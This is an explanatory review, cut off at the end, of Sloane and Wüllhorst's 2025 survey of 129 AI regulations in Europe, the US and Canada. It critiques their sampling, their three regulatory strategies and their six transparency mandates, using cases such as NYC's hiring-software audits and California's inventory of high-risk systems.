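# Sloane and Wüllhorst's review of AI regulation and transparency mandates in Europe, the United States and Canada

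## What the review asks and how it chose its 129 regulations

AI regulation is the set of rules governments use to control how companies and public agencies build and use artificial intelligence. These rules range from city ordinances that ban police use of facial recognition to the European Union's AI Act, which applies across the EU market. Many contain a transparency mandate, which is a requirement to disclose how an AI system works or how it is used. Legislators have written so many rules, and have so many more bills pending, that some researchers now survey the rules in bulk.

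In *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) gathered 129 texts from Europe, the United States and Canada. They sorted the texts by strategy: changing an existing law to cover AI, writing a new law on one AI technology or use, or passing a broad law on AI in general. They also found six kinds of transparency mandate in the texts. The journal *Data & Policy* accepted the article based on the review process at the Data for Policy 2024 conference and published it on 30 January 2025.

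Mona Sloane is a sociologist who teaches data science and media studies at the University of Virginia. According to the UVA School of Data Science, she runs a lab there for empirical research on technology and social life. Her earlier work includes "contextual transparency", the idea of tailoring information about an AI system to a particular profession. Elena Wüllhorst was affiliated with King's College London when she co-wrote the review.

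### Two questions, and a gap between two fields

The article's two research questions are which regulatory strategies appear in existing AI regulation in the three regions, and what patterns appear in that regulation's transparency measures. "Existing" regulation here includes bills that never became law.

The review's questions stem from a complaint that legislators and researchers address the same problem but seldom read each other's work. Legislators write rules that call for audits, assessments or notices, while computer scientists and social scientists develop methods for making AI "fair, accountable and transparent". That field has its own annual conference, which accepted 63 papers in 2018 and 503 in 2022. Sloane and Wüllhorst argue that this research does not start from a close reading of the rules, and they think compliance suffers as a result. If a law requires an audit without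 defining one, somebody has to decide what a good audit is, and they expect corporate lawyers to do so if independent researchers stay away. Their catalogue of what the rules require is meant to give those researchers a place to begin.

The conference figures show that the field has grown, but not that it ignores the law. For that claim, Sloane and Wüllhorst rely mostly on their own judgement as people who work in the field. They make a stronger case that writing on AI policy obscures what cities and states do, because it tends to compare great powers, setting a market-driven America against a state-driven China and a rule-making Europe. A survey that counts an ordinance in Oakland alongside an act of the EU can correct for that.

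Sloane and Wüllhorst examine what the regulations require, not whether the regulations work. They count a law that nobody enforces the same as one that has changed an industry.

### What counted as an AI regulation

Sloane and Wüllhorst define transparency first, because their rules for selecting regulations depend on it. Scholars of government distinguish the transparency of artefacts, such as a budget, from the transparency of processes, such as how officials reach a decision. Sloane and Wüllhorst apply this distinction to AI. The artefact is the system and how it functions, and the process is how people use it. They define AI transparency as mandates that make information on both accessible and available. They consider it especially important to cover both for generative AI, which serves many purposes. The same language model can draft an advertisement or rank job applicants, and a description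 of the model alone would not reveal which of the two an employer is using it for.

To enter the sample, a text had to explicitly address the functioning or operation of AI systems, but it did not have to mandate transparency. A flat ban on facial recognition, for example, meets this criterion because it concerns the operation of a system. The text also had to be legally binding in a broad sense that covers bills, laws and ordinances. Enacted, pending, stalled and abandoned texts were all eligible.

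The authors left out four groups of texts:

- regulations that only set up a committee or council;
- general laws on neighbouring subjects, such as data privacy or public finance, that do not explicitly address AI;
- rules internal to a government or an agency;
- government resolutions, unless they impose a ban or moratorium on AI.

Sloane and Wüllhorst note two exceptions. They kept the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is not binding, because of its "signaling effect" on American regulation. They also kept US executive orders on AI, which direct federal agencies but are not laws.

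Other inclusions are harder to reconcile with the criteria. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, one of only two Canadian texts in the sample, governs only the government's own use of AI. It looks much like the internal rules that the authors exclude, yet they do not list it among their exceptions. A 2022 New Jersey bill would have required the state's labor commissioner to study how AI affects economic growth. It is not obvious that such a study addresses the functioning or operation of an AI system any more than the creation of a council does. Neither case would change the overall percentages much, but they suggest that the authors used more discretion in choosing regulations than the written criteria imply.

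### Where the texts came from

Sloane and Wüllhorst drew on five free collections of AI policy:

- the OECD.AI policy observatory;
- AI Watch, a site of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre;
- the list of AI legislation that the National Conference of State Legislatures keeps in the United States;
- the US Chamber of Commerce's tracker of AI legislation;
- a map of American places that have banned facial recognition, by the campaign group Fight for the Future.

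Sloane and Wüllhorst also used Google searches with phrases such as "federal AI regulation", "2023 local AI regulation" and "2023 European AI regulation". Wüllhorst searched between June and August 2022, then used the same method again in September and October 2023.

Three of the five collections cover only the United States, and the search phrases are all in English, so some of the American dominance in the results comes from how the search was done. The facial recognition map records bans, so it probably skewed the sample of city rules towards them.

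The two rounds produced 138 texts, dated from July 2016 to October 2023. Removing nine duplicates left 129. A duplicate here is a stalled or inactive bill that legislators reintroduced word for word, in the same chamber, another chamber or another state, or an identical bill pending in two chambers at once. For example, in 2020 a New Jersey state senator introduced S 1943, a supplement to the state's 1945 Law Against Discrimination. It would have protected people from discrimination by automated decision systems (software that makes decisions or helps people make them) in areas such as banking, insurance and healthcare. It did not pass, and legislators reintroduced it unchanged in 2022 as S 1402, so the two bills count once.

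That rule seems right for a bill that failed and was reintroduced, but it doesn't cover enacted laws that copy one another. Oakland, Berkeley, Davis and Santa Clara County in California all passed surveillance technology ordinances with the same core requirements, a use policy and an annual report, and in places the same wording. The sample counts these as separate regulations, which is defensible because each binds a different local government. But the number of regulations then partly measures how widely a model text has been copied, rather than how many legislators arrived at an idea independently.

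### How the authors read and coded them

Wüllhorst and Sloane used qualitative coding, in which a researcher labels passages of text to find and count patterns. They used two types of labels, called codes: descriptive codes, which are words taken from the text, and evaluative codes, which record the researcher's interpretation of it. They summarized each regulation and its transparency requirements, then coded it in three steps.

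Sloane and Wüllhorst first coded each regulation by its own label, so a text called an amendment received the descriptive code "amendment". They then coded its scope, which was either how AI functions or a sector and the technology used there, with evaluative codes such as "facial recognition technology". Last, they coded the measures the text imposes, again with evaluative codes, such as "ban". The 2019 ordinance in Northampton, Massachusetts, which prohibits city agencies from using face surveillance, would carry both of those evaluative codes. They coded transparency requirements with the same mix of descriptive and evaluative codes.

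Sloane and Wüllhorst developed the final categories from this material. In weekly meetings, they discussed the patterns they saw and merged codes with overlapping meanings. For example, they combined all the codes for human intervention into "human in the loop", one of the six kinds of mandate. This approach suits an exploratory study, since nobody in 2022 had an agreed list of mandates to test. However, the categories and the counts come from the same texts and the same readers, and another pair of researchers might have merged the codes differently.

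### An American sample

Of the 129 texts, 116 come from the United States, 11 from Europe and 2 from Canada. Sloane and Wüllhorst also sort them into local, state, national and transnational rules, following an approach called AI localism that Sloane helped to develop as co-author of *The AI Localism Canvas* (2021). Local rules make up 22% of the sample (about 28 texts), state rules 53% (about 68), national rules 23% (about 30) and transnational rules 2% (about 3). Eight of the local regulations come from Massachusetts and seven from the San Francisco Bay Area, which together make up about half of the local group.

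Nine in ten of the texts come from the United States, so the article's overall percentages are close to the American percentages. The 13 other texts can shift any of them by about ten points at most. Comparisons between regions are much less reliable, because a single additional European text would account for about eight or nine points of the European share, and a single Canadian text for a third of the Canadian share. The sample can support statements about what American legislators, especially in the states, have proposed, but not about what is typical of Europe or Canada or how common a strategy is worldwide.

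Language narrowed the European sample further, because the team could read only English and German. The 11 European texts come from the EU itself, Britain, Austria, Germany and the Netherlands (the Dutch one presumably in translation). National laws available only in French, Spanish, Italian or Polish could not be included. Sloane and Wüllhorst reply that the EU took up AI regulation as early as 2017, which effectively halted national efforts. This has some merit, but their own sample includes a law that the German state of Schleswig-Holstein passed in 2022 on the use of AI by public bodies. The review probably also missed relevant French material, since Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024), a comparison of transparency requirements for government AI, has a chapter on France as well as one on the EU.

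The Center for News, Technology & Innovation conducted a broader review for *Journalism's New Frontier*, covering 188 national and regional documents that together apply to more than 99 countries. It looked only at how these documents bear on journalism, and its breadth came with a looser definition of regulation that included strategies and policies as well as laws.

When Sloane and Wüllhorst collected the texts, 55% were unenacted or inactive, so most of the sample was not legally binding. They accept this and call their study an examination of "aspirations and strategic directions". For that purpose, a bill that never became law is good evidence because it shows what some legislator wanted. Including such bills is a problem only if a reader mistakes a percentage of the sample for a percentage of the law in force.

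### The method against a published standard

The title calls the work a systematic review. In *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) define this as a review that uses explicit, systematic methods to bring together the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question, and they provide a checklist of 27 items to report. Systematic reviews usually cover research. *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (2022), for example, reviews 73 journal articles from the academic debate on AI regulation. Laws contain no findings to combine, so the definition does not fit a review of laws exactly, but the checklist items on searching and selecting can be applied with little difficulty.

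| What PRISMA 2020 asks authors to report | What Sloane and Wüllhorst report |
|---|---|
| Criteria for inclusion and exclusion | Detailed criteria, with two declared exceptions |
| All sources, with the date of the last search | Five named collections and Google; search rounds given by month |
| The full search strategy for each source | Example phrases for Google; no filters or search terms for the collections |
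| How many people screened each text, and whether they worked independently | No statement |
| Numbers at each stage, from records found to records kept | 138 collected and 129 kept; no count of texts screened and rejected |
| Near misses, with the reason for leaving each out | Categories of excluded text, without individual cases |
| Every item in the review | A public spreadsheet; the article itself cites examples |

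The most serious of these omissions is the number of rejected texts. Sloane and Wüllhorst cite a count by BSA, a software industry association, of 190 new AI bills in American states by September 2023. Their own sample has about 68 state-level texts from a period of more than seven years. The selection rules must explain part of the difference, since many state bills only create a task force or repeat another bill. Readers cannot work out how much of it comes from bills the search missed, because the article does not include the number of texts Wüllhorst examined and rejected.

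The contribution statement credits Wüllhorst alone with data collection and analysis, and Sloane with the concept and method. The weekly meetings allowed a second person to review the categories, but nothing indicates that a second person independently assigned texts to them. The usual check is to have two people label the same texts separately and calculate how often they agree, but Sloane and Wüllhorst report no such measure. Independent coding matters little for some labels, such as whether a text calls itself an amendment. It matters more for evaluative codes, which most of the article's percentages are based on.

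None of this shows that the work was careless. Page and colleagues designed the checklist as a guide to reporting, mainly for studies of health interventions, and they warn against using it to grade the quality of a review. But gaps in reporting prevent readers from checking the work, and in the companion paper, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, Page, Moher and colleagues (2021) add that good reporting should let others repeat or update a review. The public spreadsheet helps, because anyone who doubts a particular code can go back to the regulation. However, it is stored on Google Docs, while the PRISMA guidance recommends a repository with permanent access.

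Besides the American skew, the languages and the unenacted bills, Sloane and Wüllhorst acknowledge that their view is Western-centric. It leaves out China and India, which have large AI industries, and African countries, which have long been left out of debates on technology. They did not study how the rules came about, so they cannot tell whose concerns legislators heard or ignored. They also did not track any regulation over time or examine how engineers and companies comply.

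Sloane and Wüllhorst say less about the age of their sample, although they note how fast the field moves. They stopped collecting regulations in October 2023, fifteen months before their article appeared and some weeks before the EU's institutions reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) warns that the pace of change "quickly makes any static work obsolete" and proposes a taxonomy for comparing AI regulation across jurisdictions, partly as a remedy.

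## Sorting the regulations into three strategies

Sloane and Wüllhorst assigned each of the 129 texts to one of three regulatory strategies. They counted 54 overhauls (42% of the sample), which change an existing law so that it covers AI. Another 64 texts (50%) are novel AI regulations, which are new laws solely about AI that usually address one technology, one use, or AI skills. The remaining 11 (just under 9%) are omnibus regulations, which are broad AI laws that apply across sectors.

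### What each strategy looks like

An overhaul starts from a rule already in force. New Jersey's failed supplement to its Law Against Discrimination would have applied that law to automated decision systems. In 2017, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to add requirements for the manufacturers and drivers of vehicles with highly or fully automated driving functions. Overhauls can also relax a rule. A 2016 Dutch amendment exempts road tests of self-driving vehicles from the country's Road Traffic Act, provided the Dutch vehicle authority monitors and evaluates them.

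Some novel AI regulations address a technology, such as Northampton's ban on face surveillance, while others address a use. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, for example, requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyze their recorded job interviews.

The main omnibus regulation is the EU's AI Act, which has four levels of risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, the Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Developers have to assess these systems before sale and monitor them afterwards. The American example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed different federal agencies to act on eight concerns, from safety standards and privacy to the labor market and the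 government's own use of AI, but had no risk levels.

Sloane and Wüllhorst write that these frameworks regulate "AI itself, not the industry or application". That describes the AI Act poorly, because a system's risk level depends largely on what people use it for. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* notes that the first draft, from April 2021, focused on applications, and that lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after generative AI became popular. The Act is an omnibus regulation because it covers many sectors.

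### A test for a new law

These definitions reduce to two questions that a reader can ask of any new law on AI:

1. Does it change an existing law so that the law covers AI? If so, it is an overhaul.
2. If it is a new law, does it reach across sectors? If so, it is an omnibus regulation, and otherwise it is a novel AI regulation.

Arizona's S 1565 is one of the hard cases that Sloane and Wüllhorst name. The 2023 bill targeted AI in election machines, in the processing of ballots and in electronic adjudication, the step that settles what a voter meant on an unclear ballot. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it that April. Its sponsors wrote it as a change to the state's election statutes, so the first question makes it an overhaul, and Sloane and Wüllhorst agree, although its focus on one technology and one use suggests a novel AI regulation. The same rule in a free-standing act would have counted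 as a novel AI regulation, even though its effect on election officials would have been the same.

The first question is hard to answer because American legislators usually file new statutes in an existing code, so almost any new rule changes a law on paper. California's 2018 law on disclosing bots and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software each added duties about AI to an existing code, but Sloane and Wüllhorst call the California law an overhaul and the New York City law a novel AI regulation.

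A stricter test would be whether the older law already contained the duty. New Jersey's supplement would still count as an overhaul because the ban on discrimination came first, but California's bot law would become a novel AI regulation because the duty to disclose a bot was new. The sample includes so many state texts that the choice of test could considerably change the split between 54 overhauls and 64 novel AI regulations. The number of omnibus regulations depends less on how legislators draft laws.

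Sloane and Wüllhorst concede that the boundaries between their categories are "extremely porous". They point out that Executive Order 14110 and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making deal with AI broadly, but only where the government uses it. A 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI takes an omnibus approach but concentrates on skills and innovation. This overlap weakens the counts more than Sloane and Wüllhorst acknowledge. Each text counts under only one strategy, so two or three doubtful classifications make a large difference in a group of eleven.

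One problem is that the categories mix a law's legal form ("overhaul") with its breadth ("omnibus"). If a legislature amended an existing law to cover AI in every sector, the law would count as an overhaul, and that label would not show its breadth.

### Levels of government and the number of people reached

State and local texts are generally overhauls or novel AI regulations, while omnibus regulations usually come from national or transnational bodies. State proposals for overhauls rose sharply between 2016 and 2023. There are few omnibus regulations, but Sloane and Wüllhorst argue that counting them understates their importance because they generally affect more people. Using population data for each regulation, given in an appendix, they conclude that Europe's approach affects more people on average than America's fragmented one.

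The argument conflates strategy with level of government. Germany's traffic amendment is an overhaul that applies to a country of more than 80 million people. Population is also a rough measure of effect. Executive Order 14110 mainly bound federal agencies, and the Algorithmic Accountability Acts of 2019 and 2022, two American omnibus bills, never became law and so applied to nobody. The argument works best for the EU AI Act, which is a single text.

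Sloane and Wüllhorst also report that European and Canadian regulations "focus on omnibus regulations", whereas American ones are mostly overhauls and novel AI regulations. The claim about American regulations holds, because even if all 11 omnibus regulations were American, they would make up less than a tenth of the 116 American texts.

The European and Canadian half is based on 13 texts, 11 of them European. At least four of the European texts are road or vehicle laws: the Dutch and German amendments, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 and an Austrian regulation of 2016 on automated driving. None of these is an omnibus regulation, so at most seven of the European texts can be. Even if all seven are, moving two to another category would leave omnibus regulations in the minority in Europe. One of the two Canadian texts is the Directive, which Sloane and Wüllhorst treat as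 borderline. It is safer to conclude that the EU has passed one very broad law, while the European national laws that the article discusses are about vehicles.

### What became of the main examples

Sloane and Wüllhorst wrote that, as of spring 2024, both the EU and the United States had an omnibus approach. The American one ended ten days before their article appeared, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. He then issued an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and a successor can revoke it the same way. The typology nevertheless puts such an order in the same category as an EU act, which can't be changed without the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

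Canada had lost its own broad AI bill two weeks earlier. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have regulated companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) reports that the bill died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025. Such a bill has to start again, with three readings in each house, according to Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025). Bill C-27 would also have replaced Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, so it combined a rewrite of older law with a broad new law on AI.

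The EU AI Act is still in force, but legislators have amended it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026. Its preamble blames delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities for making compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published one of the standards for high-risk AI in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date. All the rules were due to apply by August 2027. The timeline now runs a year longer:

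| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for some content generators already on the market before August 2026 |
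| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones most of those requirements without removing them. It goes further for machinery, which no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk rules, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains. The Commission can instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law. The amendment also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements for other products where a sector's own law protects people equally well.

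The amendment's name could mislead readers of the review, because in Brussels an "omnibus" is a text that amends several laws together. Under Sloane and Wüllhorst's definitions, the change for machinery is an overhaul, since it adapts an existing sector law to cover AI. The new ban on "nudification" apps resembles a novel AI regulation because it targets one use, but legislators placed it inside an omnibus regulation. The three strategies still describe the parts of the amendment well, though none of them describes the whole amendment.

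In the United States, part of the debate has shifted from how to regulate AI to whether states may do so. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on judges and Congress.

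None of the three strategies fits these measures, which restrict legislators rather than AI systems. The moratorium might not have qualified for the sample, since it does not address how AI systems function or operate. Yet it would have affected the enforcement of many of the laws Sloane and Wüllhorst collected, three quarters of which are state or local.

### Sorting by several features at once

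*Comparing Apples to Oranges* instead uses a taxonomy of eleven features, which the research team chose drawing on interviews with regulators and independent experts. The features include whether a law is new or adapts older law, who has to comply, what penalties apply, and whether the rules take effect before or after a company releases a system. The team applied the taxonomy to one instrument each from the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil, and excluded voluntary guidelines.

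The taxonomy reveals large differences among texts that the review's definitions put together. The EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Canada's failed bill are all omnibus regulations by those definitions:

| | Who had to comply | Main target | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies | Risky uses, plus general-purpose models | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover |
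| Executive Order 14110 | Mainly federal agencies | Very powerful models | None of its own |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (never passed) | Mainly companies | High-impact uses | Fines and three new criminal offences |

Executive Order 14110 imposed one direct requirement on industry, a duty to report on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Sloane and Wüllhorst incorrectly write that the order directed only the executive branch.

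But a taxonomy with one text per country leaves out everything below the national level, including the many American state and city laws. Its American entry is an executive order that is no longer in force. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes the United States as relying on sector-specific law "rather than developing novel, AI-focused regulation". That may be a fair account of federal law, but it is a poor account of the states and cities. Only 13 texts in the review come from outside the United States, so at least 51 of its 64 novel AI regulations must be American. Some of those might count as overhauls under another reading, but probably not the bans on facial recognition.

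Coding eleven features for 129 texts would take a lot of work, especially because some, such as how far civil society took part in drafting, require evidence from outside the law. Two of them, who has to comply and what happens to those who do not, could easily be added to Sloane and Wüllhorst's spreadsheet because a coder can usually find both in the text.

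## Counting six kinds of transparency mandate and finding the gaps

Sloane and Wüllhorst also coded what each text requires people to reveal about AI. They found 157 transparency mandates and grouped them into six kinds. A regulation can contain several kinds, and 48 of the 129 regulations contain none.

| Kind of mandate | What it requires | Share of the 157 mandates | Share of the 81 regulations with any mandate |
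|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | An evaluation of a system's risks and effects, before or after release | 35% | 68% |
| Disclosure | A notice telling people that an AI system is at work | 27% | about 52% |
| Audit | A comparison of how a system behaves, or how people use it, with how it should be | 16% | about 31% |
| Inventory | A record of the AI systems an organization uses | 13% | about 25% |
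| Human in the loop | A person who supervises the system or can step in, sometimes at the request of someone affected | 8% | about 15% |
| Red teaming | Deliberate attacks on a system to find its flaws | 1% | about 1% |

The numbers of regulations in the last column are calculated from the article's rounded percentages, so all except the number for assessments are approximate.

Assessments make up 35% of the transparency mandates. Fifty-five regulations require one, which is 43% of all 129 regulations and 68% of the 81 with any mandate. Sloane and Wüllhorst write that assessments "feature prominently in most AI regulations", which is true only among the 81 regulations that contain a mandate.

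Sloane and Wüllhorst also report that 24 regulations require both an assessment and a disclosure, which is more than half of the regulations that require disclosure. These 24 do not necessarily require anyone to publish the assessment, because "disclosure" in the review usually means a notice that AI is in use. An employer could tell applicants that software will rank them without publishing its assessment of that software.

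A weakness of the review's categories is that they record what somebody has to do but not who sees the result. The review defines transparency as requiring accessible information, so an assessment that never leaves the company doesn't qualify, and some of the 55 may not be transparency mandates. Adding a column to the review's spreadsheet for the recipient (the public, a regulator, the person affected or nobody outside the company) would show which ones meet the definition.

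### Is human intervention a form of transparency?

"Human in the loop" fits oddly in the list under the same definition. The review's example is Schleswig-Holstein's 2022 law on public bodies' use of AI. A person has to take over if the technology fails or produces no result, or if someone affected asks. Public bodies also need a clear procedure for switching the system off.

Sloane and Wüllhorst count such rules because a person can only intervene in a system designed for intervention, which usually means opening up the "black box" at least partly. That is a fair reason for counting some rules, since an official who has to check a software decision on a benefit claim needs to see which facts the software used. It is a poor reason for counting rules that require an off switch, because a clerk can turn a program off and decide the case by hand without the clerk or the applicant learning anything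 about how the program works.

It seems better to treat human intervention as a safeguard that sometimes depends on transparency. Under a 2023 Illinois bill, for example, hospitals would have had to tell patients about the use of diagnostic AI, and patients could have acted on that notice by asking for a human assessment. Leaving out the human-in-the-loop category would raise the share of mandates classed as assessments from 35% to about 38% and would not change the order of the other kinds.

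### Which gaps are real

Sloane and Wüllhorst note that regulations often do not define the audits they require, that inventories are not always public or complete, and that red teaming appears in only one of the texts, Executive Order 14110. The order dates from the last month the sample covers, so the timing of the search probably explains part of the shortage of red-teaming mandates. The order has since been revoked, so none of the sample's red-teaming requirements remains in force.

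Sloane and Wüllhorst report that 48 regulations, 37% of the sample, contain no transparency mandate. They are right not to call this a gap, though it looks like the largest one, because some of these regulations leave little or nothing to disclose. Northampton bans face surveillance by city agencies, so the agencies have no use of it to disclose. A bill that orders a study of AI and economic growth also involves little to disclose.

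Bans with exceptions, unlike outright bans, still need transparency mandates. Maine's 2021 law bars officials from using facial surveillance but allows searches for some purposes, such as investigating a crime. It requires the Bureau of Motor Vehicles and the State Police to log the requests, and the logs are public records. Without them, the public could not tell whether officials were keeping to the exceptions. So a regulation without a mandate has a gap only if it lets somebody use AI and gives nobody a way to find out how. Counting only those of the 48 that meet this test would give a smaller and more useful number.

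None of these counts shows whether a mandate produced any information, but some of the review's own examples now have a record.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the review's example of an assessment. It requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for their automated decision systems. Some questions cover risk, including how the algorithm works, what kind of decision it makes, whom the decision affects and what data it uses. Others cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. The answers produce a score, which puts the system at one of four impact levels.

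The level determines which safeguards apply under the Directive. At the two highest levels, for example, a person has to make the final decision. Departments also have to publish the results of the assessment, so the results don't stay internal.

The department that wants the system also answers the questions. This is the weak point, because an overly favorable answer can lower the score and therefore the safeguards. Publication helps only if an outsider knows enough about the system to recognize such an answer.

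### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires both an audit and disclosure. Employers in New York City that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates that they use the tool.

Sloane and Wüllhorst write that the law does not define "bias audit". That goes too far, because the law requires at least an analysis of disparate impact, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out. Disparate impact means that one group does worse than another under the same procedure. The city's rules of 2023 added a formula:

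1. The auditor works out the share of each racial and sex group that the software selects. For software that gives scores, it is the share who score above the median.
2. The auditor divides each group's share by that of the most successful group. The result is the impact ratio.

If the software selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 45/60, or 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software. The rules also leave auditors to decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

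Few audits have appeared. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for them in October and November 2023, as job seekers might. They checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody outside the companies can know whether the 95% of employers for which no audit was found broke the law. Software falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same program, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. The study's term for this situation, in which a missing audit does not show whether an employer broke the law,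 is "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

A longer search had similar results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit that employers, software vendors and auditors had published up to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

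About 83% of the published audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, which they concede is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%, which is still high enough to make a ratio above 0.8 hard to trust.

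The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when too little real data exists, and at least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. An audit based on random scores can't measure how the software treats people. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same program, so an employer's published audit may include little or no data on its own applicants.

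Employers probably publish the audits that make them look good. A bad ratio can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the students found were below 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, but the second shows that some employers do publish unfavorable results.

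Enforcement has done little to change these incentives. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

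All 32 companies had already published an audit, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city had taken the companies' names from work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review could not catch the more serious violation of using covered software and publishing nothing. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their main figures match DLA Piper's.

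The department may become more active. It has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list the hiring software they use. More staff alone will not solve the problem of scope, because inspectors must still find out how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

### California's inventory of high-risk systems

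California's AB 302, the review's main example of an inventory, has a similar weakness. The 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to. "High-risk" covers systems that assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions about housing, credit or criminal justice.

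The first list, in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), was empty because none of the 198 agencies that replied, out of 204, reported a high-risk system. Yet CalMatters (2025) reported that California was using algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people.

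California's second list was better than its first, which was empty. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) contains eight systems from four of the 182 agencies surveyed. Six are in use, one is in development and one is a discontinued trial. They include software that flags suspicious unemployment claims and software that looks for AI-written text in students' work. Some were already in use when the state produced the first list, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

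The new entries contain details that people can use. One describes the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses age, gender and criminal record to predict whether a prisoner will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. Scores run from 1 to 5. People who score 5 cannot join the state's community reentry programs for men and women, and they face stricter parole supervision. The prison department cannot change an automated score, so anyone who wants to contest one has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

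But the list still depends on each agency to decide whether its own systems count. The technology department interviewed agencies that reported a high-risk system, and six others withdrew their entries after deciding that their systems did not meet the definition. Checking only the agencies that answer "yes" is more likely to shorten the list than to lengthen it. According to an opinion article in CalMatters (2026), the state has no way to verify the agencies' answers. Its writers had requested the data behind the first report and received a spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. New York City also relies on agencies to report their own tools for its inventory of algorithmic tools, a practice that state auditors have criticized, according to City & State (2026).

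In both New York and California, those who must disclose information also decide whether the law applies. One "audit" mandate counted in the review produced 18 reports from 391 employers, and one "inventory" mandate produced an empty inventory in its first year. Two laws cannot represent 81 regulations, and other mandates may work better, but these two show that a count of mandates can greatly overstate how much information reaches the public.

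### Newer laws and a possible seventh kind

The six categories describe laws on automated decisions fairly well. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which legislators replaced in 2026, required impact assessments, notices to consumers and a chance to appeal to a human reviewer, which are three of the six kinds. But it also required companies to tell the state's attorney general about discrimination they discovered, which none of the six covers.

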